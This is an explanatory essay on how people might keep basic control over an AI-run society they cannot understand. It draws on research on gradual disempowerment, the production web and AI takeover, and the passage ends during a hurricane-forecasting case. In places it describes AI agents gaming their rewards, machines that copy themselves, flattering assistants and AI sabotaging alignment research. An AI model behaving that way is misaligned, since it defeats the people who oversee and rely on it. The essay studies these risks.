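# How humans could keep basic control of an AI-run society they cannot fully understand

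## What it means to control a society without fully understanding it

In an AI-run society, AI agents do most of the work and make most day-to-day decisions in the economy and government. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks over many steps with little human direction. No such society exists yet. People living in one could not follow in detail what the agents did or why, and it is an open question how much control people would keep.

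In a hypothetical port city in such a society, the factories mostly make parts for other factories, from designs that no engineer in the city could explain. AI systems invest the pension fund, and the trustees check only its balance. Other AI systems draft the safety rules, inspect the factories and fine violators. Software monitors the streets through cameras and directs patrol drones. Each morning the mayor reads a two-page report on the state of the city, which an AI system compiled from other AI systems' reports. Crime is low and the pension fund has grown. But if something were badly wrong, it isn't obvious how the mayor would find out or what the mayor could do about it.

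In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI safety researcher Christiano (2023) described much the same world, in which AI systems run the warehouses and data centres, write most of the code, do most of the trading and would fight any war. Christiano did not think such a world was bad in itself, and expected good futures to include a period like this too.

Agents in late 2026 are well short of this, but they are improving fast. The evaluation nonprofit METR grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that on software tasks this length was about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra did not take the twelve-hour figure literally, since its margin of error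 ran from 5 to 66 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length was doubling every 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by METR's own researchers, adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

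AI models' judgment lags behind their performance on tasks with verifiable answers. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This gap matters because deciding what is worth measuring is a large part of the work that people in the port city would still have to do.

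Governments have also started to use agents, so far mostly for work a counter clerk would do. *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents* (Parazzoli and Monge, 2026) describes Ukraine's Diia.AI, which carries out public services through a chat window, and related projects in Abu Dhabi and Estonia. Estonia also plans to give AI agents digital identities so that the government can track their decisions (Aldane, *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities*).

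### Setting and getting goals

Most writing about "loss of control" to AI never defines control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define it as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain, and to attain them reliably, or "set and get goals" for short. Winning the lottery doesn't count because nobody can do it reliably, and neither does the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. The definition covers what people can bring about and leaves open whether they can command every machine involved. They point out that a farmer who cannot cook goes hungry even after a good harvest.

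Four requirements for control derive from cybernetics (the study of feedback and regulation) and management theory. To see how they work in the port city's food supply, suppose AI agents forecast demand, buy from farms, route the trucks, set shop prices and inspect kitchens.

The city must be able to set its goals and change them later. Its council might want enough safe food for every household at a price the poorest can pay. Ten years later, residents may care more about how much river water the farms use, and the goal will have to change. A city can lose this ability even while its shops are full of food, for instance if the council gets used to choosing among plans that an AI drafts. Chin and colleagues see this happening in companies that take their strategy from AI-written roadmaps. Such systems favour what is easy to count in the short term, and the company's stated aims drift from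 its real ones "without any single decision being clearly wrong". They recommend letting AI set low-level goals, which people can check soon afterwards, but only advise on high-level ones.

Achieving the goal then takes a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. In the city, sensing means collecting stock counts, prices, hospital reports of food poisoning and perhaps a survey asking people whether they ate yesterday. A person or system uses this information to decide what to do, then acts, for example by opening the grain reserve or diverting a ship. The next round of sensing measures the effects of that action.

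Chin and colleagues rely on a theorem by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, which holds that a good regulator must have a model of whatever it regulates. People can still control a system without understanding it, because the model need only capture the features that bear on the goal, and it can be held by a machine instead of a person. The council doesn't need a model of truck routing if the routing agent has one. But the council then loses independence, because its control depends on the routing agent pursuing what the council wants.

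The third requirement is enough variety of response. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a system needs responses to match the range of disturbances that its surroundings can produce. For example, a city with a grain reserve and a second port can get through a drought or a dock strike. Responses must also be fast enough. A council that meets monthly cannot act in time on a shortage that empties the shops in three days. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, so a reserve that the rules forbid anyone to open adds nothing. A council that can only switch the whole food system off does poorly on this requirement, even if the switch is reliable.

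Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. This is alignment, the degree to which an AI or institution does what people want. The goals need to fit only where they affect each other. A driver's wish to learn the guitar doesn't affect a delivery company, but a bonus for every parcel scanned at the right address can create a conflict, because the driver can scan a parcel and keep it. A food agent rewarded for each recorded delivery could exploit its reward in the same way. Two agents can also serve the city faithfully and still work against each other, if one runs down stocks to cut waste while the other builds them up in case of a bad harvest. Tighter rules help with this but reduce the variety of actions an agent can take, so an agent allowed to use only one road is stuck when that road floods.

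The requirements can fail together. Suppose households let AI agents do their shopping. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains that the agents' mistakes do not distort market prices as long as markets are large and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If the agents share a bias, such as favouring one marketplace, prices may stop reflecting what people want. The mismatch between the agents and their owners then becomes a fault in the city's sensing, and the council will act on misleading prices.

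### Control at the top without control of the details

Chin and colleagues define a person as being in control of a plausible goal if they have a system available that would reliably bring it about. Control of one goal does not automatically give control of another, even when one is a step towards the other. For example, a delivery company can get its parcels delivered on time without controlling how a driver takes a corner.

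A complete claim about control includes who has control and at what level. The sinking of the Titanic illustrates why. The ship could have stayed afloat with four compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably have reached New York, late and cold. The captain lost the ship and his life. The survivors lost their luggage and arrived late, but they kept the goals they cared about most.

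Residents of the port city could likewise have no say over truck routes or recipes and still decide that nobody goes hungry. Who has control matters just as much. The mayor may have it while the residents don't, or the firm that trains the agents may have it while the mayor doesn't. All of these cases count as "human control", and most people would find some of them alarming.

Losses at lower levels sometimes spread to higher ones. A delivery company can replace one crashed truck, but not most of its fleet after an earthquake. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies held 88% of the market for connecting businesses to language models. If most of the city's agents came from a few suppliers and shared the same blind spots, many could fail at once, like the trucks in the earthquake.

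Some social theorists reject the idea of controlling a society. They argue that people can't command a society from outside and can only disturb it and watch what happens. These theorists instead recommend observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, which Chin and colleagues reply is close to what they mean by control. The reply is fair, but this is a modest kind of control that works through constraints and incentives and often fails to achieve what was intended.

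### Understanding mechanisms, incentives and results

Partial understanding means knowing some things about a system without being able to follow how the whole works, and much depends on which things are known. Understanding the mechanism of the food supply means knowing how it produces its results, for example why the routing agent sent this week's flour through the northern depot. Understanding the incentives means knowing what makes the agents and the firms behind them gain or lose, including what training rewarded, who pays, and what happens when someone is caught cheating. Understanding the results means knowing the price of bread and the number of poisonings.

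Results show how things have gone in the places where somebody measured them. Incentives give a reason to expect the same results next year and in places where nobody measured. Knowledge of mechanisms matters most where there is no record, as with a new kind of factory or a fault that builds up unnoticed. For example, someone who knows only that bread has been cheap for ten years knows very little about whether the grain reserve exists.

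Christiano compares a data centre to a living thing because it will recover if someone damages it, and an outsider can understand its purpose without knowing how it recovers. He expects people to relate to more and more of the world in this way. The fewer details they understand, the more they will also train AI systems on the outcomes of their decisions, which makes it even more important to know those outcomes accurately.

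With human contractors, incentives often fill the gap, but an AI agent's reward is a less reliable guide to how it will behave. Hadfield and Koh compare the reward a developer sets to a contract, which can never cover every case. They conclude that AI agents optimise, but nobody can be sure what they are optimising. They cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code also suggested to a user with marital troubles that hiring an assassin might help, advice that an observer would not have predicted from the reward for insecure code.

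Jones (2026) takes a harder line in *Taming AI*, a public lecture at Gresham College in London: "If we cannot read a system, we cannot control or govern it." But Jones takes reading a system to include reading its behaviour, as well as its data and reasoning. When a system cannot be fully read, Jones falls back on trust and on guardrails such as a reactor's control rods, which limit the reaction without guiding it. This allows for some control with little understanding. Jones worries more that people will stop paying attention, as a driver becomes a supervisor and then a passenger.

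### What people already steer without understanding it

People can keep some control over things they don't fully understand. Airline passengers choose where to go and nearly always get there, though few of them could explain how a turbine works. Shareholders own parts of companies whose workings they have never seen, but they can read the accounts, vote for directors and sell their shares if they don't like what they read.

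A central bank tries to control an economy it only partly understands. It changes a short-term interest rate, watches inflation and employment, and waits a year or more for the full effect, without knowing why any particular bakery raised its prices. The US Federal Reserve began raising its rate from near zero in March 2022, when consumer prices were rising by more than 8% a year. By mid-2023 inflation had fallen to about 3%, though economists still argue over how much of the fall the Fed caused. A central bank can therefore adjust its policy using results and a rough model, but it can be hard to tell whether a good outcome came from control or luck.

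These arrangements depend on three conditions that are easy to overlook. First, some humans do understand the turbine. An engineer or accident investigator fears death as the passengers do, can explain the fault to a court, and can go to prison for hiding it. Second, change is slow. Airliner types stay in service for decades, so what investigators learn from one crash can protect the rest of the fleet, and a central bank has several meetings in which to notice a mistake. Third, people can compare sources that have reasons to disagree. In 2001, short sellers and a reporter at *Fortune* questioned the energy company Enron's accounts months before it collapsed, although its auditor had approved them. Most shareholders still lost their money, so comparing sources is far from perfect even among humans.

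An AI-run society would weaken all of these supports. Most people have never understood most of what goes on around them. Christiano, for example, says he is baffled by an Amazon warehouse. But in an AI-run society, no human would understand it either, and humans would rely mostly on AI systems to catch other AI systems that misbehave. Decisions would come faster, and the rival sources of information might all be similar AI systems. The familiar cases are therefore good evidence that a person can control something they don't understand, but poor evidence about things that nobody understands. A slow loss of human influence, or gradual disempowerment, would be hardest to spot where nobody understands what is happening.

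*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that control without understanding is not self-determination, because people cannot contest or correct what they do not understand. This is too strong as a general claim, since voters can remove a government over high bread prices without understanding what caused them. The paper also makes a narrower argument that is harder to answer: any check on whether AI systems are reliable must not rest wholly on the systems being tested, and for now such a check requires human understanding. Not everyone has to understand the food supply, but some people who are independent of the agents must know enough to tell whether the instruments are working.

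### Basic control

People have basic control of a society when they control its safety, its necessities and who holds authority, and can stop systems and reverse policies, even if they don't control the details. In the port city, residents would be able to decide how much danger to accept from crime, accidents and weapons, and to ensure that everyone has food, water, shelter and medical care. They could decide who may give orders to the agents, and take that authority away. They could also halt a system or undo a policy without losing their food supply.

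*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people do not need to approve every action, but that where safety depends on their stepping in, they need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable means of stopping it. The last condition is easy to fail, because an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards. If the port city could switch off its food agents only by going hungry, it would have little practical power to stop them.

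In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) describe a similar idea called human sovereignty, in which people keep responsibility for goals, moral and legal limits, interpreting exceptions and the final override. They only define the idea, and they acknowledge that worldwide data on human override do not yet exist. Interpreting exceptions also requires more of people than basic control does, since an AI-run economy could produce millions of exceptions.

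Basic control differs from being well looked after. Residents could be healthy, rich and content even if nothing they decided made any difference, but by the definition above they would control nothing. To have basic control, they must be able to change their minds and have the change take effect. For example, if they voted for fewer drones and accepted more burglaries in return, some of the drones would have to be withdrawn. People with basic control can choose badly and end up worse off than people without it. Some might prefer comfort without control, but they would have no remedy if the comfort stopped.

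Basic control is also different from the alignment of each single AI. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano defined an AI as intent aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants. A city full of such agents could still go wrong, and agents faithful to the owners of the port would give the residents no control. Chin and colleagues recall two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs reacted to each other until one book cost more than $23 million, which neither seller wanted. A minority of bad agents might also be enough to make a city go wrong. Hadfield and Koh describe a theoretical model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. If nobody can perfectly tell the machines that copy themselves too fast from the sound ones, the fast copiers take over, until the whole economy consists of machines making machines and human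 consumption falls to zero. A city can tolerate some misaligned agents if people can tell which ones they are, much as a delivery company survives the occasional driver who steals a truckload if someone notices and another truck can make the delivery.

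## Why institutions have served people, and how AI weakens the reasons

A bank in the port city lends to a baker because it expects the bakery to earn enough to repay the loan. The city runs an early bus to the bakery because the staff need to get to work, and it taxes their wages. This works even if the baker doesn't understand banking and the bank manager isn't kind. Much of what institutions do for people comes from needing them in this way. If AI agents did the work, much of that need would disappear.

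Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that people could lose their influence without any AI system seizing power. They trace the alignment of institutions to two sources. Explicit alignment comes from what people do to steer an institution, such as voting, striking or refusing to buy. Implicit alignment comes from the institution's reliance on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. They say implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

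They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. They do so because people steer them on purpose and because they run on human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI systems may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
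5. Economies, states and cultures depend on one another, so a fault in one can make the others worse.
6. If the faults grow together, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the end perhaps unable to feed themselves.

None of this requires an AI agent to disobey anyone. The argument depends most on the third claim, which links deliberate influence to accidental influence. The link is obvious for strikes, since a strike only hurts an employer who needs the work. It is weaker for votes, because a city could keep counting the votes of people whose work nobody needs. The argument must therefore include a reason why the city would stop counting them, or why the count would stop mattering.

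Implicit alignment also requires no understanding from anyone. If people lose that protection, they will have to replace it with deliberate control, which takes knowledge and attention.

### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, agronomists, drivers and baristas supply it mostly for their own gain, because customers can pay. Customers can pay mainly because they also do work that somebody wants. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. People's spending therefore directs most of what the economy makes, and their work produces most of it and earns them the wages they spend.

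If AI agents do the work, most of that money no longer goes to workers. It also becomes harder for people to steer the economy deliberately. Dockers in the port city have leverage when they strike because ships have to wait, but ships won't have to wait if agents run the cranes. A company with a harmful product may struggle to recruit good engineers today, but it could use capable AI instead. A boycott does little to a firm whose main customers are other firms' agents.

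Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into work that the machines could not do. People using calculators, for example, still had to know which sums to enter. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over that kind of judgment too, in nearly every kind of mental work, which would leave displaced workers with no other work to move into. If a large body of work stayed human, because machines could not do it or because customers insisted on a person, people would keep some of their influence over the economy.

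In one simplified model, AI takes over tasks until none remain for people. Wages rise at first because the remaining human tasks become more valuable, then collapse before automation is complete. The model assumes that the number of human tasks falls to zero, which is disputed, so it isn't evidence that this will happen. But it does give a reason not to treat a few years of rising wages as proof that workers are safe.

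Several pressures push firms towards AI even if their managers would rather keep people. A crane company that has a human approve every lift unloads fewer ships than a rival that doesn't, and loses the contract. Training another dispatcher takes years, while running another copy of an agent takes only computing power. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes apply to dispatchers but mostly not to agents. If people expect the job to vanish, school leavers won't train for it and companies won't pay for the training, so skilled dispatchers become scarce before agents are good enough to replace them.

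Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps far richer than now, but direct a shrinking part of what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials, or because firms stop maintaining the supply chains that feed them. Some goods might still be nearly free, so people could have endless entertainment but be unable to afford a house.

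The argument for relative loss is much stronger than the argument for absolute loss. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Wiblin (2025) that the early period would probably look very good for the average person, with better services and falling prices. The danger would come later, after the machine economy had doubled many times and some basic resource had run short. Duvenaud conceded he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep a small share of the wealth forever. But even if they kept it, a relative loss of power would be enough to end basic control.

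### Companies that trade with one another

An earlier story, from *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), takes the economic part of the argument to its conclusion. In it, competing software firms sell a "management assistant" that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their job. Another product does the engineering, including upgrades to the assistant. Companies that insist on keeping human workers cannot match the prices of automated rivals, and most close. Goods get cheaper almost everywhere, and many of the people who lose their jobs get enough severance pay to retire on.

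Automated companies also prefer to deal with each other, because they close deals faster. Firms in materials, construction, utilities and freight, together with factories that can build almost anything, end up supplying each other with everything they need. Critch and Russell call this closed loop a production web. For a while it still sells cheap goods to people outside, but it no longer needs them as workers or customers. Auditors learn little because the companies leave no records a person could read, and board members can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the web for their basic needs. Shutting it down would mean decades of hardship and possibly famine, but leaving it running uses up farmland and drinking water.

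Hadfield and Koh describe a theoretical economy with a similar outcome, in which machines make only more machines. Neither example shows how likely that outcome is, and the story is weak on who owns the companies. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI governance researcher Davidson (2025) asks why competition would ever lead AI systems to own the capital themselves. An owner who tells an agent to make as much money as possible, and never checks on it, can still compete and collect the profits. For the economy to stop serving people, either the law must let AI systems keep what they earn, or agents that spend on their owners' behalf must stop spending as the owners would wish. The second happens in the story, where the companies pursue a blend of profit, size, market share and status that they learned by imitating human managers, and nobody specified that the output should be good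 for anyone.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, habits and values as well as art and media. Recipes and ways of settling disputes spread partly because they helped the communities that used them. Harmful ideas spread too, sometimes with terrible results, but a belief that destroyed its believers eventually died out because nobody was left to hold it. This safeguard was weak, and it worked only because no idea could survive without human minds.

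AI systems can now write, recommend and read, so an idea could spread because it suits machines. In a small example from early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became a moody, occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and later models learned from the text. Other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but the character survives partly because models reproduce it easily.

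People have their own reasons to let AI into culture. It offers patience and affection that many can't easily get from other people, and it produces songs or lessons cheaply and to individual taste. Once much conversation and entertainment passes through AI, people who avoid it will miss out on both. AI also speeds up cultural change. Societies took years to learn to distrust spam and social media propaganda, and they may have less time to learn about whatever comes next.

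Kulveit and colleagues use Indigenous peoples in North America to illustrate relative disempowerment in culture. Modern tools have helped many Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach a wider public, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Human culture as a whole could likewise thrive yet have little influence on where society goes.

Davidson doubts this part because people would still be the audience. If they keep most of the money, they decide what sells, and anyone whom AI content exploits will visibly do badly, so others will copy the people who are flourishing. Kulveit replied that economists tend to take people's preferences as given, although culture largely forms them. He pointed to anonymous social media accounts whose owners have almost no money but influence what some of the world's richest people think. This is good evidence that wealth doesn't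 protect people from bad ideas, but weaker evidence that AI would push culture against human interests. As Davidson answered, people would own the AI systems that make the content, and some of those owners would be selling the opposite message.

### The state and the oil comparison

Governments need money, soldiers and staff, and until now they have had to get all three from people. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, think this need did much to make states responsive. Duvenaud told Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." A government that wants skilled workers builds schools, and one that wants a willing army has to offer its soldiers something. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law under autocrats, and became democracies about two generations later.

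Rulers' need for people to carry out their orders also limits what they can order. If the mayor of the port city told human police to fire on a crowd, some officers would have relatives in it, and some would refuse. Patrol drones would not have that reason to refuse. Officials can also bend a law when applying it strictly would be stupid or cruel, and they can leak information or resign. Tax from AI companies could replace income tax, autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, and AI systems could draft and interpret the laws. Residents might then need an AI of their own to find out what the rules were.

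Rulers would have strong reasons to make these changes. A country that kept human officers in every military decision might fall behind one that did not. AI agents would run an office at any hour for less money than human staff. AI systems that rulers could control would also be less trouble than human officials, since they would not take bribes or build a following of their own.

Duvenaud expects elections to continue but to decide less and less. Every party would promise to protect jobs, but competition with other countries would stop any of them from doing it. He also predicts that if 30% or 40% of adults had no work and plenty of time to protest, governments might find today's level of civil disobedience intolerable, and they would no longer need to let people move about freely to keep the economy going. People living on a fixed amount of public money would also have less reason to welcome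 each other's success, though Duvenaud admits that they might instead join forces to demand more.

Kulveit and colleagues support their prediction with the example of rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Such a government needs little from most of its citizens, so it has less reason to educate them, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite directly. People who pay no tax also tend to take less part in politics. Some writers call the AI version of this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that economists see in many countries rich in oil or minerals. If a government and the largest companies earn their money from AI, spending on ordinary people no longer brings them a return. The AI version could be worse for two reasons. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to prepare for a time when they will need productive citizens,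 but income from AI may not. AI could also do the work of the police, whom a government funded by oil still has to employ.

Oil states have a more mixed record than the comparison suggests. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both had long-ruling autocrats and similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway shares its oil wealth widely through a public fund. Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. Oil money seems to let rulers neglect their people without making that neglect inevitable, and much depends on the institutions that exist when the money arrives.

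This is only partly encouraging for countries with sound institutions. Norway gets about 30% of its public revenue from oil and still needs Norwegians for most of the rest. Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare in places like Oman partly to the rulers' fear of revolt, which automated police would reduce. No oil state has ever been able to do without its people altogether, so none fully tests the claim.

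### How the loss spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state may not keep each other in line, because each can influence the others for harm as easily as for good. A government can regulate a polluting firm, but tobacco companies also spent decades using their profits to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies similarly have reason to oppose rules that would cut their future profits, and the more of the economy they run, the more they can spend opposing them.

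Repairs can also move a weakness from one place to another, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Suppose agents take over most jobs in the port city, and the council taxes their owners and pays every resident an income. This replaces the lost wages, but residents now depend on the council for money and no longer fund it. Whoever controls the council can threaten to stop the payments, and residents have no taxes to withhold in response. One of the co-authors, answering Davidson, compared a worker who loses all their savings but can still earn a living with a pensioner who may starve if the pension stops.

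The same happens with other repairs. If the council protects residents from manipulative AI content by deciding what may circulate, it gains power over what they know. Giving residents more direct say over the council also gives more say to anyone who can manipulate the residents.

Pensioners, though, show that people can sometimes safely rely on the state for support. In many democracies they do little paid work and depend on public money, yet politicians still court them because they vote and because younger voters expect to grow old. So votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But no country has tried to protect everyone this way at once, with no younger workers to pay for the arrangement and no human police to enforce it.

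Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on what AI may own or decide, taxes on AI revenue, and better democratic procedures, but they expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs firms, the harder they will try to get around it, and a country that limits AI alone may end up weaker than the others. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

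### Whether power would go to AI systems or to a few people

Davidson accepts much of this, including that governments would have less reason to look after citizens whose work had no economic value, but he disputes that everyone would lose power. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps a few dozen people run them. If their AI were aligned, these leaders could get truthful advice from a system far more capable than any human adviser, and would learn that their present course would end with them losing power. Davidson thinks they could probably agree to change course because there are so few of them. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

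He does accept one point from the argument, that power could concentrate without anyone seizing it. The people who own capital and run AI companies might let competition continue while everyone else became irrelevant.

Kulveit replied that this depends on what "aligned" means. If an aligned AI does what humanity as a whole would want after full reflection, he agrees that the problem mostly disappears. But people more often mean an AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Kulveit thinks that people could still lose their influence in a world full of such systems, and that the power might not go to other people.

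He also asked whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If the systems in the port city's town hall were aligned to the town hall as an institution, they would keep it running and growing, and the mayor would sign whatever they prepared. If they were aligned to the mayor personally, the city would become a dictatorship, which the residents and the rest of the town hall would resist. Kulveit thinks the people at the top of large institutions already serve those institutions more than they command them. The British tax authority collects revenue in the King's name, as its predecessors have since about the thirteenth century, but the King no longer has any real say in how the money is raised or spent.

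The example of the King supports Kulveit's argument less well than it seems to. As another reader pointed out in the same discussion, English kings did not lose power through a slow drift that nobody noticed. Parliament's side executed Charles I and later drove out James II, the French executed Louis XVI, and later British kings knew this when they gave up their remaining power. If AI systems replaced human leaders in that way, it would be much closer to a takeover than to gradual drift. Davidson also asked what would make a government's AI bypass officials to serve the state, and why the officials wouldn't notice and correct it, but he got no detailed answer.

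A co-author suggested that leaders might instead give up power knowingly. Some might accept a deal that kept them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then left everything to their AI. Others would have to accept similar deals to keep up. Even leaders who wanted to stop might not agree on how to divide the gains from stopping.

Davidson's argument that some people would keep power is stronger than the argument that everyone would lose it, at least until someone explains concretely how the most powerful people would lose theirs. But the residents of the port city would have no control either way.

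### Whether people could respond in time

Davidson's other main objection is that a gradual loss of control would give people years to see what was happening and respond. By then they would understand it much better than they do now, and they would have AI to help. A sudden AI takeover or coup might succeed before anyone could react, so people have to prepare for that in advance. Davidson also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of fast AIs would be researching the problem, and they would probably solve it unless they were sabotaging the work.

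Davidson tried to make the best case against his own view and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Their customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, so the companies sell those. The companies also stop studying what people are losing, because the findings would make them look bad. A minority pays for truthful AI, but everyone else treats its warnings as insults. Davidson still found this scenario unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and he thinks that truthfulness might carry over to questions they can't check.

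*Gradual Disempowerment* and its critics differ partly over whether people's loss of influence could become permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence over the direction of society and have no realistic way of ever getting it back. Depending on AI does not by itself meet either condition. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds that gradual scenarios, including this one, assume that AI progress continues without interruption. A war, a financial crash or a shortage of chips could interrupt the process and give people another chance.

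But people's means of regaining influence would weaken as institutions came to need them less. Dockers could still strike when agents ran a tenth of the cranes, but a strike would be pointless once agents ran them all. At some point the council would stop needing residents' taxes, and police officers could no longer refuse an order once drones had replaced them. Each change might look harmless or even welcome when it came. So it is reasonable to delay some of the work until the problems are clearer, as Davidson suggests, but not the parts that depend on people still being needed.

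### Effects measured so far, and forecasts

The labour share, the percentage of output paid to workers, is the most direct measure of how far an economy still pays people for their work. In the US nonfarm business sector, it has fallen from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% at the start of 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It reached another low in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* fell a further 0.7% in the third quarter.

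These numbers are poor evidence for the argument, even though they fit it. Most of the fall came before modern AI, and the news site GDN Online attributes the long decline to forces such as weaker unions and globalisation. The data company Haver Analytics, which uses a different measure, finds that the share dropped from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022. Haver adds that many people expect AI investment to push the share down further, but "it hasn't happened yet". Its data stop at the first quarter of 2026, just before the latest falls, but two quarters are too few to show a cause. The business series also seems to conflict with Kulveit and colleagues' statement that labour's share of GDP has held at around 60% for over a century. Their measure covers the whole economy, and it is debatable which measure is right for this purpose. On all of these measures, workers still receive more than half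 of the income counted.

The labour share also doesn't measure who makes decisions. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to report AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and to track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. These figures could help distinguish a loss of human influence from an ordinary fall in wages.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies how people lose influence in their own everyday use of AI, and suggests how these losses could add up. Before workers compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with other workers who use AI assistants. If workers with assistants are more productive but their work reflects their values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want, even though all of it is still done under a person's name. The study presents this as a possibility and doesn't claim to have observed it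 across an economy.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person and one AI adviser that can only talk. The adviser gains control as the person stops second-guessing it, and how fast that happens depends on the adviser's own answers. A test before release might show that no single answer could do much harm, but the harm an answer could do changes as the person keeps using the adviser. The model would apply naturally to the mayor and the two-page morning report, though it includes no estimate of how quickly real mayors stop checking.

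Forecasts for the whole process are personal judgments rather than estimates derived from data. Duvenaud gives a 70% to 80% chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100, a figure that includes faster routes such as an AI takeover. Critch, one of the two researchers behind the production web, wrote in 2024 that there was a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to their extinction. Davidson thinks the most distinctive version of the danger is much less likely than either figure suggests. A few more quarters of data on the labour share would not show which forecast is closest.

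## Judging AI systems by their results

If institutions stopped needing people, people would have to steer them on purpose. The simplest way to steer something nobody understands is to judge it by its results. The port city could keep paying whichever food agent kept bread cheap and kitchens clean, and replace any agent that didn't. The council wouldn't need to know anything about truck routing, but it would need someone to measure the results in a way it could trust.

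### Hurricane forecasts

Judging AI systems by their results has worked well in hurricane forecasting. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its daily work in late June 2025, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Older models solve the equations that govern the atmosphere, while the most successful new one, from Google DeepMind, learned patterns from global weather records and nearly 5,000 past storms.

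Forecasters can't explain the model's successes or failures. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, quotes the meteorologist Michael Lowry on such models: "We don't know why they might get a forecast right." The developers can't fully explain the results either. Their model needs data about a hundred times coarser than traditional models use, and Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) calls its accuracy at that resolution an open research question.

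But anyone can find out how accurate it is. During a storm, the center issues a forecast every six hours, with positions and wind speeds for up to five days ahead. After the season, staff reconstruct each storm's path and measure how far each forecast was from it (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*). Some seasons are easier to forecast than others, so they also run a crude model that uses only how past storms moved and how the current one is moving. A forecast's skill is the percentage by which its error is smaller than the crude model's. If the crude model misses by 400 km and the forecast by 100 km, the skill is 75%.

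In the Atlantic in 2025, DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths slightly better than the official forecast for up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, it was more accurate from two to five days ahead. These comparisons leave out the season's first few storms, which came before the model was available. The model's lead grew in 2026. By early September, its five-day errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's, according to *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026).

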